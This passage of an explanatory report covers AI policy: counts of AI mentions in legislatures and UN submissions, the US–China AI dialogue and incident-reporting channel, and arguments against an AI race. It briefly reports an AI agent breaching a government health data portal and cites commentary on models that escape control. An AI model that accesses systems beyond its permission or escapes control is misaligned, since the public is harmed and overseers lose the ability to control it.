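Stanford's AI Index counts mentions of AI in legislatures. Its 2024 edition reported a rise from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023 across 49 countries, with Britain in first place. The next edition, which covered 75 countries, reported 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024. Because the two editions give different totals for 2023, only the change within each edition means much. It is also unclear how much of the 2023 rise was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT, since a lawmaker who mentions AI may be discussing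 something other than its risks, such as students using it for homework.

The CeSIA essay has narrower counts from 2026, when its author's group searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments, companies and charities.

| Subject | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
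| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

At most 30 submissions, or 2 percent, used either of the two terms for very advanced AI. Concern may be higher than this suggests, because the search could have missed submissions that discussed "loss of control" or were written in another language. The submissions also came from organisations that chose to write in, so they aren't a survey of governments. But if officials everywhere were thinking about a race to superintelligence, more submissions would probably have used the term.

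The essay also counts 40 members of the United States Congress, about 7 percent of the total, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. It gives a doubling time of roughly 5.5 months since early 2023, when the number was "a handful". That rate is inconsistent with the count, because over more than three years it would have multiplied the number by more than 100. If the handful was five people, the number has doubled about every 13 months.

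The author estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums didn't know that serious people consider AI a major danger. He has a reason to find awareness low, because he runs an organisation that briefs politicians and openly wants more money for such work. If he is even roughly right, warnings can't explain why most governments invest in AI. Many officials would also have yet to hear the argument for superintelligence, and a warning should have its strongest effect the first time they hear it.

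Politicians can respond to warnings about AI risk by seeking to restrict AI rather than racing to build it. After Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned in November 2026 about losing control of superintelligence, US Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

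### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held talks on AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Biden's officials had already discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

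Xi visited Washington later in September, and the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the White House's name for it, the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Trump claimed that Xi liked the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

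As with the White House accord, recent incidents probably did more than any essay to produce the channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the attack on Hugging Face and a later report by Australia that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a similar break-in would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

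The same concern with incidents appears in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposes that the two sides define severe loss of control and set deadlines for reporting it and consequences for failing to report. The warnings had raised these technical questions for years, but the commentary's examples are models that escape or malfunction, much like the events of that summer.

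Competition continued throughout. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips for China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers could rent. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent treated the danger of AI as a reason to compete as well as to talk, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

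The Shenzhen agreement may mean little, because VOA did not find it in any written statement. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is vaguer than Bessent's version. On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The US–China AI dialogue begins").

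Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

### Whether a race is inevitable

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. The paper points out that at most one country can win such a race, and the winner might not be the United States. Even a country that feared only its rival would have to worry about war, because a race would encourage countries to automate nuclear decisions and make each side suspect that the other was about to pull ahead.

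Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made a related argument in TIME the day after the extinction statement. She compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Someone might sprint because she expects the others to, but everyone drowns if the ice breaks. Each person therefore has a reason to walk if she believes the others will. Fudenberg and Koh's models give a similar result when the risk is high.

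If these arguments are right, a warning's claims about a rival matter as much as its claims about the danger. A government that hears that China is racing to build AGI has a reason to race too, even if nobody has shown that it is. The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI rested on such a claim.

No government can easily check what another is doing on AI. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong. China's policy documents may emphasise adoption while its laboratories work towards AGI, and a government that waited for proof of this might get it too late. Limits on large data centres would be easier to verify, because the centres use a lot of power and satellites can see them. But a better training method could make a smaller data centre just as dangerous.
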